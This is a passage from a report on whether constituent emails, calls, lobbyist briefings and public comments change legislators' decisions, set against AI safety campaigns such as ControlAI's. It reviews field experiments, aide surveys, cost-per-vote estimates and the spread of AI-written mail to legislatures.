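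Campaigns also have to persuade constituents to write, and a British experiment tested this step. In 2019 the country's main anti-Brexit organisation assigned 119,362 supporters whose MPs disagreed with them to receive one of four emails, each encouraging them to write to their MP or take similar action. Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues report in *Mobilising support when the stakes are high* that mass emails affect how much supporters lobby their legislators. They measured what the supporters did, so the experiment does not show whether any MP voted differently.

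### What the experiments leave out

Each of Bergan's two experiments covered one issue that was easy to explain and placed few visible burdens on voters. One of the issues was bullying, which few people want to defend. A bill to stop companies from training new AI models would affect investors, employees and national security policy, and legislators would hear from people concerned about all three.

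Opposition in Michigan was light, though at least one conservative Christian group opposed the bill. Some members of the coalition lobbied legislators directly. Nobody has run a comparable experiment in which both sides generated calls at the same time. An AI company that learned of a call campaign could pay for one of its own, and the two might cancel each other out.

The New Hampshire and Michigan experiments each measured how legislators voted on a bill that had already reached a recorded vote. They do not show whether messages can lead to earlier steps, such as a committee hearing or a representative's cosponsorship of the AI Kill Switch Act.

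An experiment that assigns individual legislators to be contacted or not also cannot show whether the campaign changed the law, because both groups vote on the same bill. To measure that, researchers would need to assign whole legislatures or communities. Alexander Wagenaar and his colleagues used a similar design to study local organising against alcohol sales to young people. Their trial covered 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin. Over two and a half years, organisers held 1,518 one-to-one meetings, recruited 2,415 residents and pressed for changes in local policy and practice.

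Magee reports that police, shops and event organisers changed their practices, and that alcohol sellers became significantly less likely to serve young people. In a later trial in five communities in the Cherokee Nation in Oklahoma, alcohol purchases by young-looking buyers fell by 18 points. Both trials measured practical changes outside the legislature, but they tested years of local organising, and neither targeted a state or national law.

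Camp and colleagues cite the "piranha problem", the argument that many separate influences cannot all have large, consistent and independent effects on one outcome. If a few calls from constituents regularly moved votes by 12 points, and so did pressure from party leaders, reporters, donors and lobbyists, legislators' positions would swing far more than they do. The Michigan bill may have been an unusually favourable case.

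### Would the effect shrink in a national legislature?

A national legislator's office receives far more mail than a state legislator's, so each message should count for less. Members of the US Congress typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, and perhaps 3,000 now, according to Dickens, who could not find a primary source for the newer figure. State legislators may also be receiving more messages than they used to. In 2018, 40 per cent of Americans said they had contacted a politician in the past five years, according to the economist Lucy Page. Bergan had cited surveys from 1972 to 2002 in which 28 per cent had done so. The surveys may have asked different questions, but the comparison suggests that a few emails stand out less now than when Bergan ran his experiment.

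The Michigan result can be scaled roughly by population. The smallest treatment was 22 calls, or about one for every 4,000 people in a Michigan House district. The same ratio would mean about 190 calls to a US representative. Spread over two weeks, those calls would make up about 3 per cent of the contacts at an office that receives 3,000 a week. An aide who sorts messages by subject might notice 95 calls a week about one obscure bill, but would be less likely to if a dozen other campaigns were each generating as many.

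A British MP represents about 106,000 people, close to the 91,000 in a Michigan House district, so a proportionate campaign would be only about 26 calls. British MPs may therefore notice a small campaign more readily than members of Congress would. But party whips make it harder for a call to change an MP's vote. Members of the House of Lords have no constituents.

Bergan expects messages to have smaller effects on issues that are more publicised and polarising, because legislators already know where their party and voters stand. Bullying was a low-profile issue without clear party positions. Some AI bills are still like that, and a narrow measure on incident reporting might be open to the same kind of influence. The Sanders–Casar bill is different because it has a prominent sponsor, national press coverage and organised opposition.

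Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had an advocacy group request meetings with 191 congressional offices, and varied whether the request described the attendees as local constituents or as local campaign donors. According to Magee, senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when the attendees were described as donors. The experiment measured access to legislators, not their votes, and a campaign can affect a vote without a meeting.

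### Turning percentage points into votes

Suppose a campaign contacts 40 undecided members of a 110-seat house, the size of Michigan's lower chamber, and raises their chance of voting yes by an average of 12 percentage points. The campaign can then expect about five more yes votes (40 × 0.12 = 4.8). The bill needs 56 votes to pass, so five more votes change the outcome only if it would otherwise have received 51 to 55.

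Five is also only an average. If each of the 40 members had an even chance of voting yes, the total would commonly vary by up to six votes in either direction. The number of yes votes could easily fall below a campaign's prediction even if the campaign did everything right, and could exceed it even if the campaign achieved nothing.

The calculation may be too cautious, because the 12 points in Michigan were an average over the whole legislature, including members who had already made up their minds. If the calls moved only undecided legislators, the effect on those members must have been larger than 12 points, and a campaign that could identify them would gain more than five votes. But legislators do not always reveal that they are undecided, and some who have already decided say they are undecided to be polite.

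Dickens estimates how many messages it takes to change the result of a vote. He starts with the shifts in the New Hampshire and Michigan experiments and reduces them to be conservative. He then uses congressional voting records to estimate how often a shift of a given size would have reversed a result, and accounts for the number of legislators the campaign must write to.

The following example uses round numbers rather than his inputs. Suppose that one message to each of Michigan's 148 legislators raises support by 0.3 points, and that each extra point reverses 3 per cent of results. Those 148 messages would then have a 0.9 per cent chance of changing the outcome, so it would take about 16,000 messages to change one outcome on average. His median estimate is 17,000.

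| Legislature | Messages per changed outcome, median (90 per cent range) | Cost, median (90 per cent range) |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 17,000 (6,200 to 130,000) | $440,000 ($31,000 to $3.8 million) |
| California | Not given | $3.1 million ($220,000 to $27 million) |
| US Congress | 2.2 million (810,000 to 17 million) | $58 million ($4 million to $500 million) |

Dickens estimates the cost at about $26 a message, which is the value of the volunteers' time. He assumes that each person writes their own letter and that the writers resemble his readers, who have higher incomes than average. Form letters would take about a tenth of the time but would persuade less, and he does not know which gives better value. He thinks the New Hampshire emails were probably mostly form letters, so one of his two sources may not match the personal letters in his model.

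Dickens's estimate for Congress depends mainly on scaling. He multiplies by the ratio of the US population to Michigan's, about 34, and doubles the result because Congress attracts more attention. These steps give a factor of about 70, but his median for Congress is about 130 times his median for Michigan, so other assumptions in the model must account for the rest. None of these adjustments comes from an experiment on Congress.

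The model also assumes that every message adds a little influence, which the Michigan experiment does not support. Sending 17,000 messages to 148 legislators means about 115 each, and in the experiment 65 calls to a legislator did no better than 22. If the first few calls have most of the effect, a small campaign gets more influence per message than the model implies, and the last several thousand messages in a large one add almost nothing. Dickens warns that the figures apply only to campaigns of normal size and that nobody could guarantee a result by paying for millions of messages. He suggests reading the figures as probabilities, so that 19,000 messages would give a 1 per cent chance of changing a vote in Congress.

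ControlAI reports 160,000 messages to lawmakers. At Dickens's central estimate of 2.2 million messages per changed vote, that gives about a 7 per cent chance of changing one vote in Congress, and his range gives 1 to 20 per cent. But the messages went to lawmakers in both Britain and the United States. If half went to Congress, the 7 per cent figure would fall to under 4 per cent. Dickens has no estimate for the British Parliament, where his calculation from American voting records would be misleading because whips control votes.

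Even the 4 per cent assumes that all 80,000 American messages concerned the same vote and arrived shortly before it, as the calls in Michigan did. Dickens notes that ControlAI's form letter raises concern about the risk to human existence without mentioning any particular bill. His model multiplies the shift in votes by the chance that the shift reverses a result, so it doesn't apply to messages that aren't about a vote. Such messages might still persuade a lawmaker to take a meeting or sign a statement. ControlAI's own estimate counts signatures won by email, which are at least something the campaign was asking for.

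## Experiments with briefings and lobbying

Advocates who brief legislators can explain what a bill would do and cost, which most constituents can't. Researchers have tested whether this information changes legislators' positions by giving it to some of them, chosen at random. None of the experiments concerned AI, and most took place in state legislatures.

### Four experiments with three lobbyists

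Between March 2016 and March 2018, Camp and colleagues ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two unnamed state legislatures, one in the Southeast and one in the Northeast. In each experiment a lobbyist gave randomly chosen legislators information about pending proposals that mattered to the lobbyist's clients.

The first experiment covered 81 of the 99 members of the southeastern lower house, which had few staff and met for about four months a year. The lobbyist was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who raised money for veterans and interviewed legislators on his own public-access television show. Legislators knew him, though he was not a highly paid professional. All 16 bills would have helped veterans, but each had drawbacks. One cut income tax for disabled veterans at the state's expense, and business groups opposed another that encouraged paid leave on Veterans Day.

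In an experiment by Camp and colleagues, an advocate met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list in their offices and briefed each of them on four randomly chosen bills. A staff member of the legislature's Veterans' Caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' issues, gave the same information to 25 of another 29. Legislators cosponsored a bill 16.3 per cent of the time when nobody was due to brief them on it, 13.5 per cent when the advocate was, and 26.7 per cent when the staff member was.

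The staff member appears to have raised support by ten points, but more than half of that gap was due to chance. His briefings happened to cover two bills unusually often that many legislators were cosponsoring anyway.

As a made-up example, suppose 80 per cent of legislators would cosponsor each of the two popular bills without a briefing, and 7 per cent would cosponsor each of the other 14. The average would be about 16 per cent, close to the actual average. The staff member had 29 legislators with four bills each, or 116 briefings, and an even draw would put 14 or 15 of them on the popular bills. If the draw put 25 there, about 23 per cent of his briefings would be followed by a cosponsorship even if he persuaded nobody.

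Camp and colleagues removed this distortion by comparing briefed and unbriefed legislators' support for the same bill. The staff member's effect fell to 4.0 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The advocate's effect was minus 1.2 points, with a margin of about 4. The staff member's effect and its difference from the advocate's could therefore both be due to chance. The researchers still conclude that staff have an advantage in credibility, partly because the same staff member had produced a similar effect the year before.

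The other three experiments took place in the northeastern legislature, where members earn high salaries and sit all year. In two of them, the lobbyist worked for a private college that wanted money for graduate student aid and for campus buildings. Legislators can't cosponsor a single line of a budget, so the researchers counted tweets instead. The lobbyist emailed about 200 legislators asking them to tweet their support for both programmes, but sent each a one-page research report on only one of the two. This separates the effect of the report from the effect of being asked.

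In 2016, legislators tweeted support three times with the report (1.4 per cent) and six times without it (2.9 per cent). In 2017, when the lobbyist also sent a paper copy by post, they tweeted support five times with the report (2.4 per cent) and seven times without it (3.4 per cent). In the fourth experiment, the president of a colleges' trade association emailed about half of 196 legislators, and none of the 196 tweeted.

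The 2016 and 2017 results make a large effect very unlikely, but they do not rule out a gain of one or two percentage points, which would be a rise of a third or more from a base of 3 per cent. A tweet is an unusual measure of influence. The college's lobbyist told Camp and colleagues that tweets would be a big "win" for his work, but the researchers accept that lobbyists may have more influence behind the scenes. When the trade association's president wrote to legislators, dozens of colleges were already meeting them for an "Advocacy Day", so one more email might have made little difference.

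### Briefings from a member of staff

Adam Zelizer, one of the three researchers, gave the previous year's briefings himself as an intern for the Veterans' Caucus and reports the results in his dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018). Over about a month he approached 76 legislators and briefed 74 of them in person, each on four veterans bills, again drawn from a set of 16. He gave them a one-page report on each bill and told them that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. One bill would have stopped military officer-training courses from counting towards the credit limit on a state scholarship, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year.

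Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills on which he was due to brief them and 8.1 per cent of the others. The 304 planned briefings were associated with 41 cosponsorships, about 25 of which would probably have happened anyway. Adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators lowered the estimate only from 5.4 percentage points to 5.0, so the popularity of particular bills doesn't explain the gap this time.

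Information could also reduce support. One bill contained a serious drafting error, and Zelizer's briefings covered it critically. Legislators scheduled to be briefed on the bill were about 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor it and 17 points less likely to vote for it. Zelizer singled out this bill after the experiment, so the results are only suggestive, but they support his view that the briefings did more than remind legislators that the bills existed.

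The briefings mainly influenced legislators who tended to cosponsor the bill sponsor's other bills. A briefing made almost no difference when the legislator and sponsor had little in common, but at an average level of similarity it raised the rate of cosponsorship from 5.1 to 10.7 per cent.

Legislators may also pass on what they learn. In Zelizer's combined data from both years, legislators were 3.5 percentage points more likely to cosponsor a bill if he had briefed a colleague in the same office suite. But the effect was zero in the first year's data alone, so the estimate depends on the second year, when the draw of bills was very uneven.

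In a separate experiment, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members discussed randomly chosen bills at its meetings. The rate of cosponsorship rose most among members of the party opposite the sponsor's, by about 4 points. This is the only one of these experiments in which information clearly had a larger effect across party lines than within them, though it covered only about 25 bills.

The evidence that staff persuade legislators better than lobbyists do is weaker than it looks. Camp and colleagues compared one staff member with one advocate, and the staff member was also a researcher on the project. Legislators may have responded to his manner or preparation as much as to his position as a staff member. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change US senators' minds on a subject as prominent as Obamacare.

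### Dinner invitations and donors

The setting of a meeting may matter too. For *Social Lobbying* (2022), Grose, Lopez and colleagues worked with a lobbying firm that randomly divided the members of California's legislature into three groups. The firm asked one group to meet in their Capitol offices, asked another to meet in a local restaurant, and left the third alone. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a state policy and post about it on social media. Legislators in the restaurant group did so more often than the others, and office meetings made no detectable difference.

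The size of the effect is unclear. Camp and colleagues put it at 12 percentage points and describe it as the result of taking a staff member to dinner. The researchers' own summary, *When lobbyists and legislators socialize, lobbyists are more likely to get what they want* in Good Authority, puts it at more than 25 points. Refused invitations seem unlikely to explain the gap, because the summary reports that a high share of both groups took part. Both figures have a wide margin of error, since California has only 120 legislators, or about 40 per group.

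Meals had the least effect on legislators whose views were far from the interest group's, which matches Zelizer's finding about like-minded sponsors. Meals may work because the guest has time to listen, while office meetings get interrupted. Office meetings failed in California, and campaigns that brief legislators on AI in their offices use the same format.

A campaign needs a meeting before it can brief anyone. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman measure how much it helped to describe the visitors as donors. Their experiment involved CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group that was seeking cosponsors in 2013 for a bill to ban a chemical. All the group members it proposed to bring had donated to political campaigns, but it said so in only a randomly chosen third of its emails, and it never suggested that they had given money to the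 legislator it was contacting.

Nearly half of the offices granted some kind of meeting, and the difference in that rate between offices that knew about the donations and those that didn't could easily be chance. But the offices that knew were more likely to offer a meeting with someone senior. A member of Congress or chief of staff agreed to attend in 8 of these 64 offices, compared with 3 of the other 127. Including legislative directors and deputy chiefs of staff, the figures were 12 of 64 and 7 of 127.

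Better access did not measurably increase support for the bill. Nine legislators cosponsored it during the study, in equal proportions across the groups, and some of them had never replied to the request. Nine cosponsors are too few to show much about whether access affects support, and Congress never voted on the bill.

Groups without donors can also seek access by showing that constituents have mobilised. In *Getting a High Heel in the Door*, a field experiment with state legislators, women were twice as likely as men to answer a simple meeting request from a women's issue group. When the request signalled that constituents had mobilised, men were twice as likely to reply as they were to the simple request, and the gap effectively closed. A volunteer AI group can honestly make that kind of appeal, while a company whose executives give to campaigns can point to both constituents and donations.

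### What lobbying records show

Most research on lobbying compares records of who lobbied on which bills with what the legislature did, rather than running an experiment. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where organised interests must report the bills they lobby on and the side they take. Lobbying predicted what happened to bills, especially when lobbyists opposed them. It did not win the votes of the committee members who handled each bill, but it strongly predicted which bills got onto the agenda.

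Money matters less in lobbying than is commonly thought, according to a long-running project by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues. *Partners in Advocacy* draws on interviews with more than 300 advocates and information on more than 2,000 who worked on 98 randomly chosen federal issues between 1999 and 2002. Officials responded to the overall line-up on each side of an issue, not to any one group's resources. Butler and Miller cite a 2009 book by Baumgartner and colleagues as evidence that lobbying tends to reinforce existing policy and has a limited effect on what governments do. These two claims are compatible because lobbyists who defend existing law succeed when the law stays the same.

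Such records can mislead because lobbyists choose which bills to support. Suppose lobbying has no effect at all. A legislature considers 200 bills, and a committee chair supports 100 of them. Forty of those 100 pass, and 5 of the other 100 pass. Lobbyists prefer bills that are likely to pass, so they support 80 of the bills the chair supports and 20 of the others. About 33 of the 100 bills they support will pass, compared with 12 of the 100 they don't. A researcher who didn't know about the chair's support would conclude that lobbying nearly tripled a bill's chances of passing.

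The error can also hide real influence. Kalla and Broockman point out that donors may give most to legislators whose support is in doubt and nothing to those already on their side. Even if the money worked, the legislators who received it might look no friendlier than the rest. Lobbying would look ineffective for the same reason if lobbyists concentrated on doubtful legislators.

Federal law does not require groups to disclose which members of Congress they contact, so Serlin and You (2025), in *Lobbying and Legislative Representation*, inferred contacts from the campaign donations of the lobbyists each group hired. They found that lobbying had a small effect on votes, and that conservative groups tended to lobby legislators from conservative districts. This method would miss any contacts made by an AI safety charity whose staff make no donations.

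A record of which bills passed doesn't show how they changed beforehand. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?* explains that lobbyists often offer a legislator help in return for changes to a bill they dislike. If an AI company got the audit requirement removed from a bill and then supported the bill, which passed, the record would show the company's support but not the change it had obtained.

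### Whether expertise counts for more on AI

AI policy has some of the features that made Zelizer's briefings on veterans policy effective. The legislature he studied had no committee devoted to veterans, and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented them. After an earlier joint committee on veterans closed, the median House member's rate of cosponsoring veterans bills fell from 12.5 to 4.7 per cent. Zelizer takes this as a sign that members cosponsor less when they lack information. Few legislators know how developers train or test an AI model, and in Congress many committees share the subject. A clear explanation of a bill on AI incident reporting might therefore have more effect than another briefing on tax.

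The veterans' advocate's results are evidence against this. He worked in the same legislature on the same kind of obscure bills, with good connections and no rival lobbyists, but had no detectable effect. The margin of error allows for a gain of up to about 3 points. But if legislators' lack of knowledge were enough to make them persuadable, he should have done better.

Legislators' unfamiliarity with an issue may even make an advocate's job harder, because if they can't judge the information, they have to judge the person who brings it. Camp and colleagues note that in a standard model of lobbying, legislators largely ignore advice from people whose goals they consider extreme, while information that legislators can verify may count for more. An aide can read the AI Kill Switch Act and confirm that it requires developers to keep a means of shutdown, but has no comparable way to check a campaign's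 estimate of the chance of human extinction, and the visitor offering that estimate may also want a worldwide ban.

AI companies face the same suspicion, since legislators know what they stand to gain. Either side might do better by giving its evidence to people legislators already trust, such as committee staff, parliamentary researchers or a cross-party group. Zelizer names all-party parliamentary groups as the nearest equivalent of his caucus in a parliamentary system. But neutral staff will also explain what is wrong with the proposal, as Zelizer did with the faulty bill.

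His results also help in interpreting the share of briefed lawmakers who agree to a request, such as the more than one in three who back ControlAI's statement in Britain. About 60 per cent of the cosponsorships that followed his briefings would have happened without them. The proportion is probably lower for a campaign's own statement, because a lawmaker is unlikely to sign a text nobody has mentioned. But a lawmaker may sign because of the request and not because of anything learned in a briefing, as with the signatures ControlAI has won by email alone.

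### One briefing or years of contact

Lobbyists would object that these experiments don't resemble their work, which depends on knowing people for years. *Learning by lobbying* (Awad, Judd and Riquelme, 2025) describes each contact as partly a way to make it easier to win later. An experiment that ends within weeks would count the effort spent on early meetings but miss most of the benefit.

The design of the four experiments strengthens this objection. All three lobbyists already had good relationships with both the legislators they briefed and those they did not, so the experiments measured the effect of one more briefing but could not measure the effect of the relationships.

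The experiments also left out some of the most important legislators. In the 2016 tweet experiment, the researchers had to exclude a few party leaders because the lobbyist would not leave their treatment to chance. In the trade association's experiment, they excluded chamber leaders and the holders of key committee posts. If lobbying works mainly by deciding which bills get onto the agenda, as Butler and Miller found, its effect would be concentrated among the legislators these experiments excluded. Camp and colleagues accept that lobbyists may have more influence while legislators are still drafting a bill or choosing what to consider. Their own interventions came late.

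In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists mostly give legislators who already agree with them time, research and other resources that their offices lack, rather than trying to change minds. ControlAI's ready-made ban bill is an example of this kind of help, and a count of new cosponsors or signatories would not include the help it gave Alex Sobel's office.

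The limited evidence on repeated contact is discouraging. The college lobbyist ran the same campaign two years in a row, so Camp and colleagues could compare legislators who received his research in both years, in one year or in neither. Support was 1.2 per cent among those who received it twice and 2.4 per cent among those who never did. But these figures represent only one tweet and two tweets respectively, and two emails a year apart hardly amount to a relationship with a legislator.

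The objection is weaker for AI campaigns than for established lobbyists. A volunteer visiting an office for the first time has no relationship to draw on, so a trial of a single briefing matches that situation fairly well. If anything, the experiments overstate a newcomer's influence, since the veterans' advocate had good connections and still had no success. The results may not apply to a campaign that has held regular meetings for several years, which no experiment has yet tested.

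Campaigns could produce better evidence with little extra effort. A group that can't brief every member of a chamber at once could brief them in random order and compare those it has briefed with those still waiting. It would also have to send the waiting members the same request in writing, to isolate the effect of the briefing. Keeping some members waiting for years would show the value of a relationship, but few campaigns that believe the danger is urgent would agree to that.

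## What legislators and their staff say about contact

Experiments on contact are few and small, so campaigners often rely on what legislators' aides tell researchers. The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that trains congressional offices and citizen advocates, has surveyed aides since 2004. In its newest ranking of kinds of contact, from 2015, about 190 chiefs of staff, legislative directors and other aides judged how much influence each kind might have on a member of Congress who had not yet reached a firm decision. *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, 2017) gives the share who answered "some" or "a lot".

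| Contact with the Washington office | "Some" or "a lot" of influence |
|---|---|
| Visits from constituents | 94% |
| Contact from constituents' representatives | 94% |
| Individual emails | 92% |
| Individual letters by post | 88% |
| Phone calls | 84% |
| A lobbyist's visit | 83% |
| Form emails | 56% |

Only form emails scored clearly lower than the other kinds of contact. The gap between visits and individual emails is about four aides, and combining "some" with "a lot" hides how strongly aides felt. Suspicion may explain part of the low score for form emails, since 47 per cent of aides in the same survey believed that most identical messages were sent without the constituent's knowledge or approval.

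According to the Congressional Management Foundation's summary of *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017), 91 per cent of aides would find it helpful to hear how a bill would affect their district or state, but only 9 per cent hear this frequently. A group fighting a new data centre can easily supply such local detail, but a campaign about human extinction will struggle to, because the risk is the same everywhere.

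The Foundation surveyed senior aides again in late 2023 for *State of the Congress 2024* (2024). Only 138 of more than 2,700 replied, and the questions were about how well Congress functions, so campaigns still quote the 2015 ranking.

### How an office handles its mail

For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes interviewed 18 chiefs of staff and legislative directors about incoming messages. Offices generally log every call, email, letter and fax in a database and sort them by issue and position. When House Republicans introduced a bill to repeal Obamacare in 2017, aides used these records to count messages for and against it. Aides review the issues that drew the most messages at weekly meetings with the member, and often include the count when they recommend how to vote.

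Some offices count form emails the same way as personal ones. Most interviewees in a study summarised in Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators* found form letters annoying, but a constituent's form email ranked above a personal message from someone outside the district.

Samantha McDonald, who surveyed staff in 26 offices, is more doubtful that the counts matter. She notes in LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress* that recent studies found little evidence that offices have a coherent way of considering citizens' opinions when deciding policy. Both accounts could be right if offices consult the database before a major vote and mostly ignore it the rest of the year.

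Estimates of how much mail Congress receives differ widely. In 2016 the Congressional Research Service estimated that Congress received hundreds of millions of electronic messages alone each year, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016). *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication* reports 105 million communications of all kinds in 2000 and more than 200 million in 2004. The 2004 figure averages about 7,200 a week for each member, several times the 1,000 to 1,500 that was typical in 2013. Senate offices may account for much of the difference, since some receive over 25,000 items a week.

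Dickens's current figure of 3,000 messages a week comes from a 2023 article about managing "81 million messages", according to a footnote in *Writing Your Representatives*. If 81 million is a yearly total, that is about 2,900 a week per member.

Offices also do casework, which means helping constituents deal with federal agencies. House offices opened an average of 10 to 51 new cases a week and Senate offices 40 to 325, according to an informal 2024 survey reported by Roll Call (2026). Aides described a deluge of calls and casework in early 2025, when the Trump administration froze funds and fired federal workers (Roll Call, *‘Overwhelmed and underwater’*, 2025).

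Legislators' offices tend to put casework ahead of policy. For *A field experiment on legislators home styles*, Butler, Karpowitz and Pope (2012) had real people send about 1,000 letters to nearly 500 state and federal offices. Offices at both levels were more responsive to requests for help than to letters about policy. The researchers think that legislators help constituents partly to earn freedom to pursue their own policy goals, and that offices are organised around this priority. The experiment recorded what offices did rather than what they claimed to do, but it measured responses to letters, not support for a policy. A letter in favour of a ban on superintelligence is a policy letter, the kind to which offices were less responsive.

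Casework can still influence policy. In 2014, for example, caseworkers documented a pattern of misconduct at veterans' health facilities in Phoenix, according to Roll Call. The House is now piloting Case Compass, a tool that pools casework so that members can spot trends. If many people who had lost money to voice-cloning scams asked their representatives for help, their requests might be more likely than form letters to prompt a hearing.

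### Whom legislators notice, and what they get wrong

Miler, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, interviewed a random sample of more than 80 House members and senior aides. She found that when they considered an issue such as healthcare, fewer than a third of the relevant constituent groups in their district came to mind.

Contact was the most consistent predictor of which constituents legislators noticed. If a district's doctors called about once a month and its hospital managers never did, the member was three times as likely to consider the doctors' interests. Members were also far more likely to take part in committee hearings on behalf of constituents they noticed. But Miler did not randomly assign contact, and some groups may write mainly to members who already take an interest in them.

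When an AI bill could affect software firms, teachers, artists and people living near data centres, a legislator can picture all of them. People who fear superintelligence share no workplace or trade, so a legislator may not think of them unless they write or call.

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues tested how well congressional aides knew what voters wanted. In August 2016 they emailed senior aides in every congressional office, and 101 replied, a 9.6 per cent response rate. Each aide estimated what share of the constituency would agree with each of five policies. The researchers compared these guesses with estimates of local opinion based on large national surveys.

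Aides' guesses about opinion in their districts were often far off. Support for background checks on gun sales ranged from 73 to 95 per cent across districts, yet 91 per cent of aides underestimated it. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing Obamacare, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. Long experience in Congress did not make aides more accurate, and a tight election race rarely did. Their guesses leaned towards their own opinions, and aides who relied more on business and conservative groups were further off.

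All five issues were prominent, and Congress had recently considered bills on each. Aides probably know even less about local opinion on licensing AI developers. A district poll like Butler and Nickerson's could correct their impressions.

The researchers also asked aides to imagine that their office had received letters about a bill, and varied who had sent them. When the letters came from employees of a large local company, 62 per cent of aides thought they were at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions. The figure was 34 per cent for letters from ordinary constituents and 29 per cent for letters from members of a non-profit citizens' group.

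Each group had only 17 to 36 aides, so the size of these gaps is uncertain. Aides were also not significantly more likely to say they would mention the employees' letters to their boss. The result is still unfavorable to AI safety groups, because their supporters' letters would fall into the category that aides trusted least, while a large AI company could ask its own staff to write.

### How far to trust the answers

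Aides have good reason to say that constituents matter most, because saying otherwise would embarrass the member they work for. About 80 per cent of the aides Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed called constituents' opinions extremely or very important to their advice, yet most could not say what those opinions were. Lobbyists told Dickens that legislators give more attention to them than to constituents. He points out that both sides may be repeating what it suits legislators to tell them.

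The Foundation's list also left out campaign contributions, so no aide could rank donors above constituents. Fitch and colleagues explain the omission by saying that official staff work separately from campaigns and that donors rarely come up in policy meetings.

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues used a list experiment to get more candid answers. They showed half the aides four kinds of people, such as a union representative, and asked how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had donated to their member's campaign. Because aides gave only a number, nobody could tell which items they had counted.

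The first half averaged 2.84 and the second 3.30, which implies that about 45 per cent of aides had gained a new perspective from a donor group. Given the margin of error, the true share could be anywhere from zero to nearly 100 per cent, so this is very weak evidence. Even if aides did gain a new perspective, the money may not have persuaded anyone.

Aides say constituents have more influence than lobbyists, and Yan's experiment with phone calls gives this view some support. But 83 per cent of aides also said a lobbyist's visit has influence, and Camp and colleagues could not detect that influence.

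The evidence conflicts more sharply on form emails. Aides rank them last, yet the largest effect on votes came from the New Hampshire emails, which were probably mostly form letters. A form email may be easier to notice in an office that gets little mail.

Aides say they count messages carefully, which is also hard to reconcile with the Michigan experiment, in which extra calls made no detectable difference. They rate constituents' visits highest, but apparently no experiment has measured how visits affect votes.

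### Messages written by AI

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators answer AI-written mail as readily as mail from people. They sent emails on six issues, including gun control and reproductive rights, to more than 7,000 state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the rest. According to their account for Brookings, response rates differed by 2 percentage points overall and did not differ on three of the issues.

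Some legislators wrote personal replies to AI-written letters, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. One AI-written letter claimed to be from a 15-year-old girl whose friend had become pregnant. A form letter in reply does not prove that anyone took the sender for a person, because an office may send one to anyone who seems to live in the district.

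Today's models write far better than GPT-3, so the small gap in replies has probably closed. But aides now know that any letter might be written by AI. In *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) set out to study how this awareness affects political attitudes and behaviour.

There is little direct evidence of how much AI-written mail reaches Congress. Ken Ward, who runs the House's digital services, testified in December 2025 that citizens and advocacy groups were already using AI to reach and influence members. He gave no figures in his opening statement, which is printed in the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026).

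In Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (2026), eight current and former officials described how AI-written proposals from congressional offices and outside groups were straining the House lawyers who draft bills. Requests to those lawyers rose 72 per cent in the first 60 days of the current Congress, according to RadicalxChange, though AI may not explain the whole rise. The group expects constituent mail to be affected next, but it is also urging offices to try software that would help them cope.

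Neblo (2025), in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, told the same hearing that even before AI, cheap digital channels could make messages seem less authentic to staff. Aides have been able to spot organised campaigns by their repeated wording. Kreps notes that investigators recognised fake comments to a federal agency in 2017 the same way, but that AI can now make every message unique.

Aides probably rated individually worded emails far above form emails because individual wording used to show that someone had spent time on the message. If aides stop believing that it does, they may discount all email and give more weight to visits and to people they already know. Campaigns whose supporters write their own emails would then lose influence too.

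Legislators' offices are also adopting AI. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025. An aide told reporters that staff were still not supposed to enter constituents' data into AI tools, but that he did not know all the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Ward has proposed storing each member's constituent data in a form that approved software could use. An invitation to cosponsor a bill could then arrive with figures on which constituents support or oppose it. Members would see message counts as they decide whether to cosponsor, so campaigns would have more to gain by faking constituents.

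## Written comments in public consultations on AI

US agencies publish most of the comments they receive, whereas legislators' offices keep their mail private. Researchers can therefore compare what companies, campaigns and citizens told regulators with the rules that followed. For AI, they have studied the comments but not yet their effect on rules, because many of the consultations haven't produced any.

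### Who supplies evidence on AI

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the sources cited in comments to US federal agencies. They searched the Federal Register for eight terms, such as "large language model", and got 208 results. From these they kept 40 dockets (public files on one proposal or question) from 10 agencies. Each docket had to be closely related to AI, and the agency had to have published something in response, such as guidance or a report.

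The 40 dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers discarded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, because earlier work suggested that such comments rarely have much substance. Individuals wrote about 80 per cent of the discarded comments, and nearly all the rest were form comments. The researchers also removed attachments, unreadable files and near-identical copies, which left 2,664 comments. The results therefore describe the most detailed fifth of the comments and show little about what ordinary citizens wrote.

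The researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations. On comments they had marked up by hand, it found 81 to 90 per cent of the citations, and about 80 per cent of what it extracted was correct. They sorted 26,540 cited sources into websites (more than half), research articles, government documents and legal sources.

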